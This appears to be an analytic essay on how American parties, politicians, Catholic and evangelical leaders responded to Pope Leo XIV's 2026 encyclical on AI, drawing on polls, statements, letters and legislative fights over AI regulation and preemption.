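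### The quarrel over Iran and the pope's ratings

A month after Pope Leo's election, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans viewed him favorably. AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 1,158 adults in which 48 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans had a favorable view. The margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the difference could be due to chance. Among all adults, 10 percent viewed him unfavorably, and 46 percent did not know enough about him to have an opinion.

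Many Americans got to know Pope Leo better through his dispute with President Trump. In April 2026 Trump warned that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran's leaders did not open the Strait of Hormuz, and within hours Leo called his words "truly unacceptable". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump* reports that Trump then posted that Leo was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy" and claimed that the Church had chosen him only because Trump was president. It also reports that Leo said he had "no fear of the Trump administration". Leo had criticized a threat of war and not the Republican Party, but voters who took their cues from Trump now knew that he disapproved of the pope.

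The polling company YouGov surveyed Americans for The Economist that month. Leo's net favorability (the percentage with a favorable view minus the percentage with an unfavorable one) was +76 among Democrats and −13 among Republicans. Republicans who called themselves supporters of MAGA, Trump's movement, gave him −27, while other Republicans gave him +14. The table lists these ratings with others from different surveys, some of which covered only Catholics, so the rows do not show a single trend.

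| Survey | People asked | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, June 2025 | All adults | 48% favorable | 42% favorable |
| Smith, August 2025 | Catholics | 89% favorable, 2% unfavorable | 84% favorable, 6% unfavorable |
| YouGov, April 2026 | All adults | Net +76 | Net −13 |
| Smith, May–June 2026 | Catholics | 84% favorable, 5% unfavorable | 72% favorable, 22% unfavorable |
| PRRI, 2026 | Catholics | 79% favorable | 67% favorable |
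| The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026 | Likely Pennsylvania voters | 75% favorable, 7% unfavorable | 40% favorable, 37% unfavorable |

The two Pew surveys that Smith reports are the best evidence of change, because Pew asked Catholics the same question before and after the quarrel. Leo's favorable rating fell by 12 points among Catholic Republicans and by 5 among Catholic Democrats. The second survey included 1,848 Catholics, perhaps 800 of them Republicans or Republican leaners, so the 12-point drop is unlikely to be chance. The encyclical probably did not cause the drop, because Pew began interviewing on 26 May, the day after the encyclical was released, and YouGov had already found a wide gap between the parties in April.

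Most Catholic Republicans still liked the pope, but they disagreed about who was to blame for the quarrel. In the Pew survey, 28 percent thought only Leo had been too critical of Trump, 21 percent thought only Trump had been too critical of Leo, and 11 percent faulted both. Another 40 percent faulted neither or gave no answer. A large share of Catholic Republicans seem to have avoided choosing between their church and their party. Among Catholic Democrats, 68 percent faulted only Trump. Catholics who attended Mass every week gave Leo his highest rating, 85 percent favorable, even though frequent churchgoers are more Republican than other Catholics.

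In April, YouGov found that Pope Leo's net favorability among Catholic Republicans was only +15, compared with +50 in Pew's later survey. YouGov polled in the week after the quarrel and probably reached far fewer Catholic Republicans, so Pew's survey is the more reliable measure of their settled opinion.

The Pennsylvania poll is the latest with a breakdown by party. Siena University helped conduct it, and Don Levy, who supervises political polling there, thought the dispute over Iran had likely caused Leo's poor standing with Republicans. Only 592 people answered the question about the pope, and Leo went to college in the state, so the poll is weak evidence about the country as a whole. But it suggests that Republicans' opinion of him had not recovered by August. Among independents, 64 percent viewed him favorably and 16 percent unfavorably.

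In June, Leo had the highest rating of any public figure in a poll described by Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, with a net favorability of +37, compared with −17 for Trump. This national average does not show the differences described above. The campaigners for AI regulation who most needed Republican votes could not rely on Leo's popularity.

### Agreeing with the words and siding against the speaker

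From 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov also asked Americans whether they agreed with five lightly edited statements about AI, without saying who had made them. Two were from Leo. Eighty-three percent agreed with his statement that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 61 percent agreed with his statement that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they do not abandon humanity's capacity for relationship and love. People who disliked Leo agreed with his statements about as often as people who liked him. YouGov inferred that his ideas about AI were less polarizing than other parts of his papacy.

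In the April poll, YouGov had shown people three of Leo's remarks on war and peace. Between 64 and 73 percent agreed with each, and more Republicans agreed than disagreed with all three. But when the pollsters asked people whom they agreed with more on the Iran war, 66 percent of Republicans chose Trump and Vice President JD Vance, and 10 percent chose Leo. Democrats chose Leo by 85 percent to 4. Catholics as a whole chose him by only 42 percent to 31.

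Together, the two polls suggest that many Republicans accept what Leo says until they have to choose between him and Trump. That's plausible, and it fits what researchers found about Francis and the climate. But the comparison can't establish this, because the polls covered different subjects in different months and asked different kinds of questions. One asked only whether people agreed with a statement, while the question about Iran set the pope against two politicians most Republicans supported. A Republican could consistently want diplomacy to "recover its role" and still think that Trump was handling Iran correctly.

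The two statements on AI were also easy to accept because neither mentioned a regulator, a treaty or a ban. Majorities also agreed with optimistic remarks by the heads of Google (65 percent) and OpenAI (54 percent), so agreeing with Leo did not mean opposing the industry. People did not agree with every statement, though. Only 22 percent accepted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, and 50 percent rejected it.

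To properly test whether Leo's name changes opinions, researchers would show one of his requests, such as independent oversight of AI companies, to two randomly chosen groups, one with his name and one without. A third group could see his name along with Trump's reply. Researchers would need to report Republicans' results separately. On climate change, Francis's name backfired with Catholics who already disapproved of his leadership. If Leo's name has the same effect, the backlash could be a serious problem for him, since more than a third of Pennsylvania's Republicans now view him unfavorably.

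### How far the parties differ on AI

Opinion on AI was less divided than opinion on the pope. The table combines two Economist/YouGov polls with a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, taken in mid-May, a week before the encyclical came out. The late July figures come from YouGov (2026).

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (29 May–1 June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
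| AI is advancing too quickly (25–27 July) | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| Regulation should put the public interest before innovation (May) | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| The United States should coordinate with other countries on AI (May) | About 60% | 50% | About 40% |
| Oppose a data center in their own community (29 May–1 June) | 64% | 63% | 52% |

The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too quickly fell by 10 points in two months, while the share of Democrats fell by 3, so the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 12. The July poll had 1,559 respondents and an overall margin of error of about 3.3 points. If a third of them were Republicans, the margin for that group would be about 6 points, and a change between two such polls would have to exceed about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance. The Republican decline just exceeds that threshold. The growth in the gap could still be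 due to chance, because it combines the errors in four separate figures. Two polls can't establish that views on AI are becoming partisan. A few more, with the same question, would show whether Republicans are really becoming less worried.

Republicans were also more hopeful than Democrats about how AI would affect their own lives. In the early June poll, 46 percent of Republicans expected a positive effect and 28 percent a negative one, while more Democrats expected a negative effect than a positive one. Republicans who think AI is moving too fast may therefore have more to lose from strict rules, and may be easier to dissuade from supporting them.

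The parties disagreed most about international cooperation. In a Fox News poll taken before Leo published his encyclical, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. That gap of about 20 points is too wide to be sampling error. Three quarters of Republicans agree with Leo that AI rules should protect the public first, but he considers international institutions the most urgent need, which aligns him with most Democrats on this issue.

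### Vance, Sacks and Trump

The administration's first response was friendly. Vance, a Catholic convert, called the encyclical "profound" the day after its release, though he admitted he had not read all of it. He said that moral principles never change but that people have to apply them to new technologies, just as new weapons require an updated just-war doctrine. He was glad the pope was trying to do this. National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026) also reports his earlier complaint, about Iran, that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and let the president dictate public policy.

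The two remarks are compatible. If the encyclical is about morality, Vance can admire it and still leave AI policy to Trump. Reagan's officials took the same approach to the American bishops' 1983 letter. Vance's praise still helped Leo, since it showed Catholic Republicans that they could take the document seriously without betraying their party.

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, raised the main policy objection. He praised Leo for writing that AI must serve human dignity, but asked how people could stop governments with sweeping power over AI from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens", according to the National Catholic Reporter. He called this "the real alignment problem" in a longer extract published by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. Researchers normally use "alignment" to mean getting an AI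 system to pursue its makers' intended goals, so Sacks was saying that misuse by governments would be more dangerous than misbehavior by the AI itself.

Sacks's worry is reasonable, and Leo shares some of it, since he writes in the encyclical that the state should not absorb the individual or the family. But Sacks was arguing against sweeping power, and a law can grant less. It could let inspectors check whether a new model is safe without giving them control over what citizens read. His position would also leave the same surveillance tools with private companies, which can sell them to governments. Still, he answered the pope on the substance and did not tell Catholics that Leo was partisan or out of his depth, as critics had told them about Francis in 2015.

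Trump was blunter, calling concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax" and describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. On 28 September a reporter on the papal plane asked Leo about catastrophic risks from AI. He said he was not in panic mode and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that he did not think they were "fake news". The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) described Leo's encyclical as a call for a slowdown as well as regulation, which goes further than his plainest requests.

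The headline named Trump, although Leo had not. Until then, a Republican could reject the pope's views on Iran and treat AI as a separate matter, but now Leo and Trump were contradicting each other on AI as well.

Trump's actions were less consistent than his words. The night before Leo spoke, Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown. The day after Leo spoke, Trump and several technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that would let independent auditors assess the companies' systems. The Dialog's *Pope Leo calls for AI safeguards* reports that Trump told Time magazine the same week that he would not "kill a thing based on phony threats". He thus accepted a weak form of the independent oversight Leo had asked for while denying the danger that would justify it. The same article cites an AP-NORC poll in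 which 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, so he had reason to offer voters some oversight.

### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, made a religious argument against the pope's position. Thiel is a Protestant with close ties to Trump and Vance. He has lectured for several years on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power over the world before Christ returns. He gave four of these lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and published the essay *The Pope and the Antichrist* in the conservative religious journal First Things in July.

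Thiel's argument starts from a warning in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel reads the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*. He argues that frightening technologies make people willing to accept whoever promises to protect them, and that this protector will ask for global authority because the dangers are global. Fortune (2026) describes the figure Thiel expects as someone who talks of ethics and coordination, harmonizes regulations and cites existential risk to justify sweeping powers. Thiel drew on *A Short Story of the Antichrist*, a 1900 novella by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, and on the writings of Pope Benedict XVI.

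In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, Thiel and Wolfe list AI and nuclear weapons among the existential dangers that young people understand and fear. They regret that Benedict did not teach the young about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the end. Thiel and the supporters of regulation therefore agree that AI could be disastrous, but they disagree about whether a world authority set up to prevent the disaster would be worse.

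Thiel's objection to world government doesn't depend on belief in the Antichrist. People can flee a national tyranny, or other countries can resist it, but a world government would leave nowhere to go. His argument is weak where it moves from international rules to world government. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their independence when they signed the missile treaty of 1987. Thiel could reply that missiles are easier to count than computer programs, so a treaty on AI might need much more intrusive inspection. That is a good reason to limit inspectors' powers, but it doesn't justify having no inspection. Leo has also asked for institutions whose decisions people can challenge, which is the opposite of what Thiel fears.

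Critics have also questioned Thiel's sources and motives. David Gibson, who directs a center on religion and culture at Fordham University, argues in an analysis quoted by RELEVANT that Thiel misreads Benedict, who was writing about the future of the Church, not predicting when the apocalypse would come. Fortune observed that the Antichrist Thiel describes closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

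Gibson also called Thiel's outlook "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview". If Gibson is right, that outlook could matter politically, because it gives believers a religious reason to disagree with a pope, which the Republicans who dismissed Francis on climate change did not offer. Evangelicals who already expect a false peace before the end of the world may find that reason more persuasive than a pope's teaching.

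Thiel has also said that Leo's calls for regulation made the pope a "Chinese communist agent", according to the National Catholic Reporter. In closed lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, recordings of which Politico obtained, he suggested that Leo had taken up AI to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. He also said that Leo and former President Barack Obama both knew AI was unpopular and wanted to take advantage of its unpopularity. He said the Democrats had no ideas, "but they can at least oppose AI". Tuddenham (2026) notes in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Obama had recently urged Democrats to develop a clear plan for the technology.

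Thiel began to code Leo and his cause as Democratic, although voters in both parties might support them. His explanation also implies that the public agrees with Leo, since nobody can gain popularity by attacking something people like. The lectures had small audiences, and most people who know of them learned about them from news reports. But according to the National Catholic Reporter, Vance credits Thiel with a large part in his conversion to Catholicism, so Thiel's opinions can reach the administration without press coverage.

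### Conservatives who wanted to claim the encyclical

Other conservatives agreed with much of the encyclical. In *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, Daniel McCarthy, editor of the conservative journal *Modern Age*, agreed that AI must answer to the human good, that a few executives hold too much power over it, and that companies should not choose their own guardrails. He disagreed with Leo about who should control the companies. The encyclical calls the United Nations an essential instrument, but McCarthy questioned how democratic such organizations are by the pope's own test, which is whether citizens can elect and replace their leaders. He thought AI moved too fast for committees of governments, unions and businesses, and wanted a strong president with a national mandate to deal with it.

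McCarthy accused Leo of embracing "a broadly liberal and internationalist agenda" that even included global warming. He added that regulation would need the support of Trump's voters, and that Leo should learn to speak their language. The Fox News poll supports him, since Republicans want the public protected but do not want to coordinate with other countries, so a national regulator would suit them better than an international one. But McCarthy's own solution depends on the president wanting to use the power, and Trump was soon calling the danger a hoax.

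His complaint about global warming also shows how an older dispute can affect the response to a new encyclical. A reader who had rejected Francis's encyclical found the same subject in Leo's, which gave him a reason to distrust the rest. An opinion column on the Fox News website, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, went further and likened Leo to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, because both worried about companies replacing workers to raise profits and hoped for a revival of labor unions.

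Devan Patel, a consultant who attended the launch in Rome, argued the reverse in the Washington Examiner article *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). He found common ground between Leo and the populist right in protecting children online, keeping people in meaningful work and rejecting the idea that technology should transcend human nature. He read Leo's warnings about surveillance as a criticism of the Chinese government, which is nearly the opposite of Thiel's charge. He recalled Vance saying in May 2025 that the Church was equipped to give moral leadership on AI and the American government was not.

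Patel advises clients on dealings between Washington, Silicon Valley and Rome, so he has a professional interest in good relations among them. He still acknowledged that the administration wants AI for defense while Leo asks for restraint, and that the administration's deregulation has benefited technology executives whose power Leo criticizes. He recommended building on what both sides could accept. Supporters of the encyclical could probably win Republican votes this way for a law on chatbots and children, but it would be much harder to win them for a ban on autonomous weapons.

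### Members of Congress

Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, made more use of the encyclical than any other member of Congress. In August he co-led a bipartisan delegation to Europe, where members attended the pope's general audience and Khanna spoke with him. In *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI*, Khanna (2026) described the trip as mainly about national security and competition with China. After the trip, he wrote to the heads of eight companies, asking how they would align their technology with the encyclical. In his letter to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Khanna (2026) wrote that Leo had offered an ethical framework for AI "more clearly than any other global leader".

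The Republicans on the trip were at least willing to be seen with the pope four months after his quarrel with their president. But we can't tell from Khanna's press release what they thought of the pope's teaching, and the letters didn't commit anyone to supporting a law.

Anthony Granado, an official of the American bishops' conference who meets regularly with politicians, described a warm reception in Washington. "A lot of people are listening," he told the National Catholic Register in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. But Granado's job is to persuade these politicians, and people are usually polite about a pope when speaking to a representative of his bishops. In Minnesota, legislative staff asked the state's Catholic conference to have its chaplain lead a study group on the encyclical.

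The bills in the article are better evidence of how the parties were working together. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors. It had 76 co-sponsors from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in November 2025 that employers report the jobs they cut because of AI. Both bills predate the encyclical, so Leo did not create this cooperation. Neither had become law months after he published it. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told the National Catholic Reporter that she did not expect the encyclical to drive legislation, though it could influence important conversations.

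In the autumn, several Republican candidates broke with Trump's call for more AI data centers, according to The Dialog. Leo had also warned of the environmental damage that such centers cause, but the candidates were responding to Republican voters, half of whom did not want one nearby.

### Anthropic at the launch

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke alongside Leo at the encyclical's launch (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia 2026). National Catholic Reporter (2026) described Olah as an atheist seated among cardinals and theologians, and called him and Leo an unlikely pair promoting a partnership between the Church and the AI industry.

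The Church's decision to share the stage with an AI company caused unease. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote of fears about involvement with "the very digital devil" that the encyclical claims to warn against. The obvious objection is that the company gained moral credit from appearing with the pope, while the Church made itself look less independent of a business it may need to criticize. In the Vatican's defense, Leo wanted to influence the people who build these systems, and he could hardly do that without talking to them.

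The text does not read like a favor to the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Leo argued for regulation that technology companies had pressed the White House to oppose, and that he called for a moral reassessment of the concentration of computing power in private corporations. Anthropic is one of those corporations, but it was not the only one with access to him. Executives from Google, Amazon and Meta met the pope briefly that spring and then spent several hours with a senior Vatican official, according to a Politico report relayed by TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants lobbied Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Those meetings were private, though, and only Anthropic's founder appeared beside Leo on the day.

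The choice could also hurt Leo with Republicans in particular. By September Anthropic was asking for a slower pace of development, and Trump was calling attempts to limit AI a conspiracy by his opponents. A voter who believed Trump could conclude from the launch that the pope was helping one side, while a left-wing voter could conclude that he was helping a corporation. Both would have had little reason to think so if Leo had shared the stage with rival companies or with none.

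### The pope in the midterm campaign

For the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, Letters from Leo, a reader-supported newsletter that campaigns for the pope, asked Catholics to sign a "Pope Leo Voter" pledge to vote with a conscience formed by their faith. In *Pope Leo XIV Cast His Ballot*, the newsletter claimed more than 10,000 signatures and said its voter guides, which covered 94 races in 28 states, had reached more than 100,000 people. Nobody has checked these figures independently, and they don't show how anyone voted.

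The guides listed AI and the dignity of work as issues alongside abortion, immigration and war. Letters from Leo's *Why Pope Leo XIV Wants Every Catholic to Vote* said that the guides did not score or endorse candidates. But the newsletter expressed political opinions of its own, lamenting "the horrific MAGA encroachment" in the same post that counted the pledges. Its report on Leo's speech to AI researchers on 30 October, *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, opened by asking readers to take the pledge and ended by reminding them that Americans would vote on Tuesday.

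Leo had not mentioned an American election in the passages the newsletter quoted, but a Republican who read about the speech there would have found it in an appeal from an opponent of Trump. Ten thousand signatures are too few to affect many races. They are still a warning for a church that wants both parties to listen, because a pope's supporters can tie him to one party as easily as his opponents can.

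Leo himself voted in the election by mail, becoming the first pope to take part in an American general election, according to PBS News' *Leo XIV has become the first pope in history to vote* (2026). Before he became pope, he took Democratic ballots in the 2008 and 2010 primaries and Republican ones in 2012, 2014 and 2016, according to county records described in Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV Requests a Mail Ballot to Vote in the Midterms*. Illinois does not register voters by party, and his vote in this election is secret.

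## Evangelical leaders and joint church lobbying on AI

Pope Leo XIV lost support among Republicans when he quarreled with Donald Trump. Some of the evangelical leaders who took up AI, by contrast, had supported Trump for years and could raise the subject with him as friends. Others joined rabbis, labor unions and Democrats in campaigns against his administration's policy, and a few did both.

### Southern Baptist statements from 2019 to 2026

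The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI in Washington on 11 April 2019. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first. One was Richard Mouw, who had written about the Catholic bishops' nuclear letter in the 1980s. The statement's 12 articles cover subjects including medicine, work, war and privacy, and each lists what the signers affirm and what they deny.

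The signers accepted that AI could inform moral decisions, but denied that people could hand over responsibility for them, because God will judge only human beings. Leo made a similar argument in 2026 when he called machines tools and not persons. The signers also wrote that they did not fear the future, since nothing people create can defeat God's plan. But the commission's president, Russell Moore, said no other issues kept him awake at night the way AI did.

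David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, found the statement strong on theology but weaker on practical problems. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed the text, thought it should have included more about how sin affects the people who develop AI. The omission was surprising because evangelicals on both sides of the nuclear debate had argued from human sinfulness. If developers are as sinful as everyone else, people outside their companies should probably check their work.

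In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptists' annual meeting passed a resolution asking for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, as Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reported. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* called the convention the first national denomination to take a definitive position on the subject. A former head of the commission wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that delegates approved the resolution overwhelmingly, and that such resolutions, though not binding, are a serious indication of where Southern Baptists agree. The vote is better evidence of members' views than a letter signed only by leaders, though delegates are more committed than most churchgoers.

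The delegates met again in June 2026, two weeks after Leo published his encyclical. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists the 11 resolutions they adopted, which cover subjects such as immigration, assisted suicide and antisemitism, but not AI. The closest is on the church "in a digital age", but its text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about worship and states, for example, that nobody can be baptized online. The delegates may have thought their 2023 resolution was enough, but they didn't treat AI as urgent in a year when other evangelical leaders were campaigning on it.

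### The letter to the "AI President"

On 21 May 2025, two ministers published an open letter to Trump. Johnnie Moore, a public relations executive who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* reported about a dozen signers. Fox News reported 18 a week later, and others could sign through a web form.

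The signers included Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God. One of his predecessors, Thomas Zimmerman, said in 1983 that nuclear weapons were not a priority for the denomination.

The signers of the letter to Trump called him "the AI President". They wrote that Divine Providence had made him the world's leader so that he could guide AI, and that God had positioned him "for such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. They wanted developers to move quickly on useful AI tools, such as those for medicine, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

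Their one specific request was for an advisory council, or an existing agency with the same task, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. It would include people of faith, ethicists and others without a mainly commercial interest. They did not ask for a law, treaty or pause. They said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly rather than slow down, and that America had to win the AI race, but not "at any cost".

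A Republican could agree with all of this without criticizing Trump, which was the letter's main political strength. In 1983 Ronald Reagan had asked evangelicals to help him defeat the nuclear freeze, so they had to choose between the president and the freeze. Moore and Rodriguez avoided that kind of choice by asking Trump to lead their cause. But few Democrats would sign a letter that credited God with Trump's return to office. The request was also so modest that Trump could have granted it without changing his policy.

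The letter's praise also hid a disagreement with Trump. Perrigo pointed out in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump had accepted the idea of a race with China to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. A country that refuses to build machines it can't control might lose that race. The signers could answer that the real goal is to build the best set of useful tools, but they did not explain what America should do if China built the dangerous machines anyway. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had faced the same problem and proposed a verifiable agreement between the two superpowers, whereas Moore and Rodriguez did not propose any agreement.

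Moore told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted the United States and its allies to dominate the new age, but he feared weapons, the loss of office jobs and uncontrollable machines. He also feared too much regulation, and blamed "bad, paranoid policy" for stopping nuclear power in America for 30 years. He envisioned a nonpartisan council independent of lobbyists.

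The letter seems to have had no effect on Trump's policy. Seven months later, Chow (2025) listed it among Christian efforts to influence politicians in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, but reported no response from the president. Trump later tried to block state laws on AI, and in 2026 he called concerns about AI going rogue a hoax. The voluntary standards he and technology executives agreed on that September rely on auditors, not on a council of ministers and ethicists.

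### The Future of Life Institute's part

The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had asked AI laboratories to pause, hosted the letter on its website. Its representatives also shared it with journalists, according to Perrigo. The Institute has also invited religious groups to apply for grants to organize on AI "at a religious grassroots level", employed a liaison to American faith groups, and paid for teaching materials described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. In October 2026 it helped hold the Vatican meeting at which Leo set out his requests.

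One objection is that an advocacy group was borrowing the authority of ministers for its own cause. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, a commenter made a similar complaint about a different project, writing that nobody in the field should be "trying to manipulate religious beliefs we don't share". The commenter also doubted that the approach would work, because many evangelicals have heard such appeals before and distrust them.

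The May letter gives the objection some support. The letter's central distinction, between useful tools and machines nobody can control, is also the Institute's, and Moore repeated it almost word for word when he signed one of the Institute's statements that October. But the letter's signers rejected a slowdown, which the Institute was best known for requesting. If the Institute influenced the text, it either compromised or thought Trump would not listen to anything stronger. Moore also had his own reasons, and he kept making the argument under his own name for months.

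AI companies also court ministers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Anthropic as the most assertive company, at least in public. Brian Boyd, the Institute's faith liaison, told the newspaper that there was "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach. Critics could make the same complaint about the Institute. In both cases, it would help if ministers disclosed who had approached them and who had paid for the work.

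### The moratorium on state AI laws

Church leaders had more allies when they took up the issue of federal preemption, in which a national law or order prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. States that refused to comply could have lost federal money for broadband internet.

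Several Catholic bishops who chair committees of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) wrote to Congress on 9 June 2025. According to the summary in the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), they asked for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles and "reasonable policy considerations". Because the letter came from committee chairmen, it did not bind Catholic politicians.

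On 23 June, a coalition of religious leaders wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose the moratorium. They argued that people close to a community often know best what it needs, that the Founders meant Washington to share power with the states, and that a moratorium would leave AI largely to big technology companies (Logos & Sofia, 2025). They also called the broadband condition coercion. The signers included an imam at Duke University, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The association publicized the letter and added that people, not machines, are made in the image of God.

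The case for states' rights appeals to conservatives, and the case against corporate power appeals to people in both parties. The signers also made agreement easier by defending the states' right to regulate without saying much about what the rules should be. They wanted protections for children and workers, and a strong federal framework that would not replace state laws. Someone who feared that AI could cause human extinction and someone who only wanted to ban fake pornography could both sign.

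The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, which means at least 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted against a measure their own party had put forward. But *States fight Trump's AI push* (2025) reports that Republicans had been fighting among themselves over it, so some of the 99 must have supported the moratorium until it was clearly going to fail. We can't tell from the vote which opponents persuaded them. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman, lists faith groups among those opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. She also cites a Gallup survey in which 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, so clergy were joining a cause that was already popular with both parties.

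### Preemption after the Senate vote

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Officials from both parties objected again (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). On 24 November, 43 religious leaders wrote to Congress through the coalition Word & Wisdom (2025), reusing most of the June letter and reminding lawmakers of the Senate vote. The new signers included nearly 20 rabbis and Mat Staver, founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel.

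The AI safety organization Americans for Responsible Innovation promoted the letter in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, written by Chris MacKenzie, the organization's vice president of communications. MacKenzie told Chow that clergy are valuable because some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith".

Sludge's *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO* (2025) reported that Trump turned to an executive order in December. A November draft would have created a Justice Department task force on AI litigation and could have tied broadband money to states' AI policies, according to Particle's *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push*. In June, the religious leaders had called that funding condition coercion.

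By 2026, Republicans were also fighting over AI in the states. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis supported a bill that would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News reports that the state senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to hold a vote. Activists from Humans First, a group that calls itself nonpartisan but has many members from Trump's movement, went to his office to demand one. White House adviser David Sacks called the group "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

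Sacks connected AI regulation to censorship, which many conservatives already opposed. Brad Littlejohn, who helps lead Faith Family Technology, a network of religious leaders and policy experts, told Chow that conservative Christians had cared most about Trump's fight against censorship but were now realizing that AI was the bigger battle. If Littlejohn is right, Sacks's charge will matter less as voters learn more about AI, though it may persuade voters who have never thought about AI.

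Senator Josh Hawley broke with the administration's light-touch approach by sponsoring a bill on AI companions. Chow reports that Littlejohn's network helped shape the bill's final text and talked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast, a leading voice on the right against the moratorium. This suggests that religious leaders had some influence, but Chow's quotes about it come from campaigners, not from the politicians they hoped to influence. There is no good evidence that Hawley, DeSantis or the Republican senators who rejected the moratorium acted because of clergy or publicly cited them. Private advice can improve a bill, but it doesn't show churchgoing voters that their church leaders support it.

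### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Some evangelical leaders also called for a limit on AI development itself. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Moore, Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, among the signers. Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

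Moore and Kim had gone further than Pope Leo, whose plainest requests concern how people use AI. Moore now called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and thought them unnecessary because simpler tools could provide the benefits. If he is right about those tools, a prohibition would sacrifice little, but if a superintelligence would find cures much sooner, people could die waiting for them, and supporters would have to weigh those deaths against the risk of losing control. Moore and Kim also don't explain in their statement how to enforce the prohibition on other countries, which matters a great deal to someone who believes America must win.

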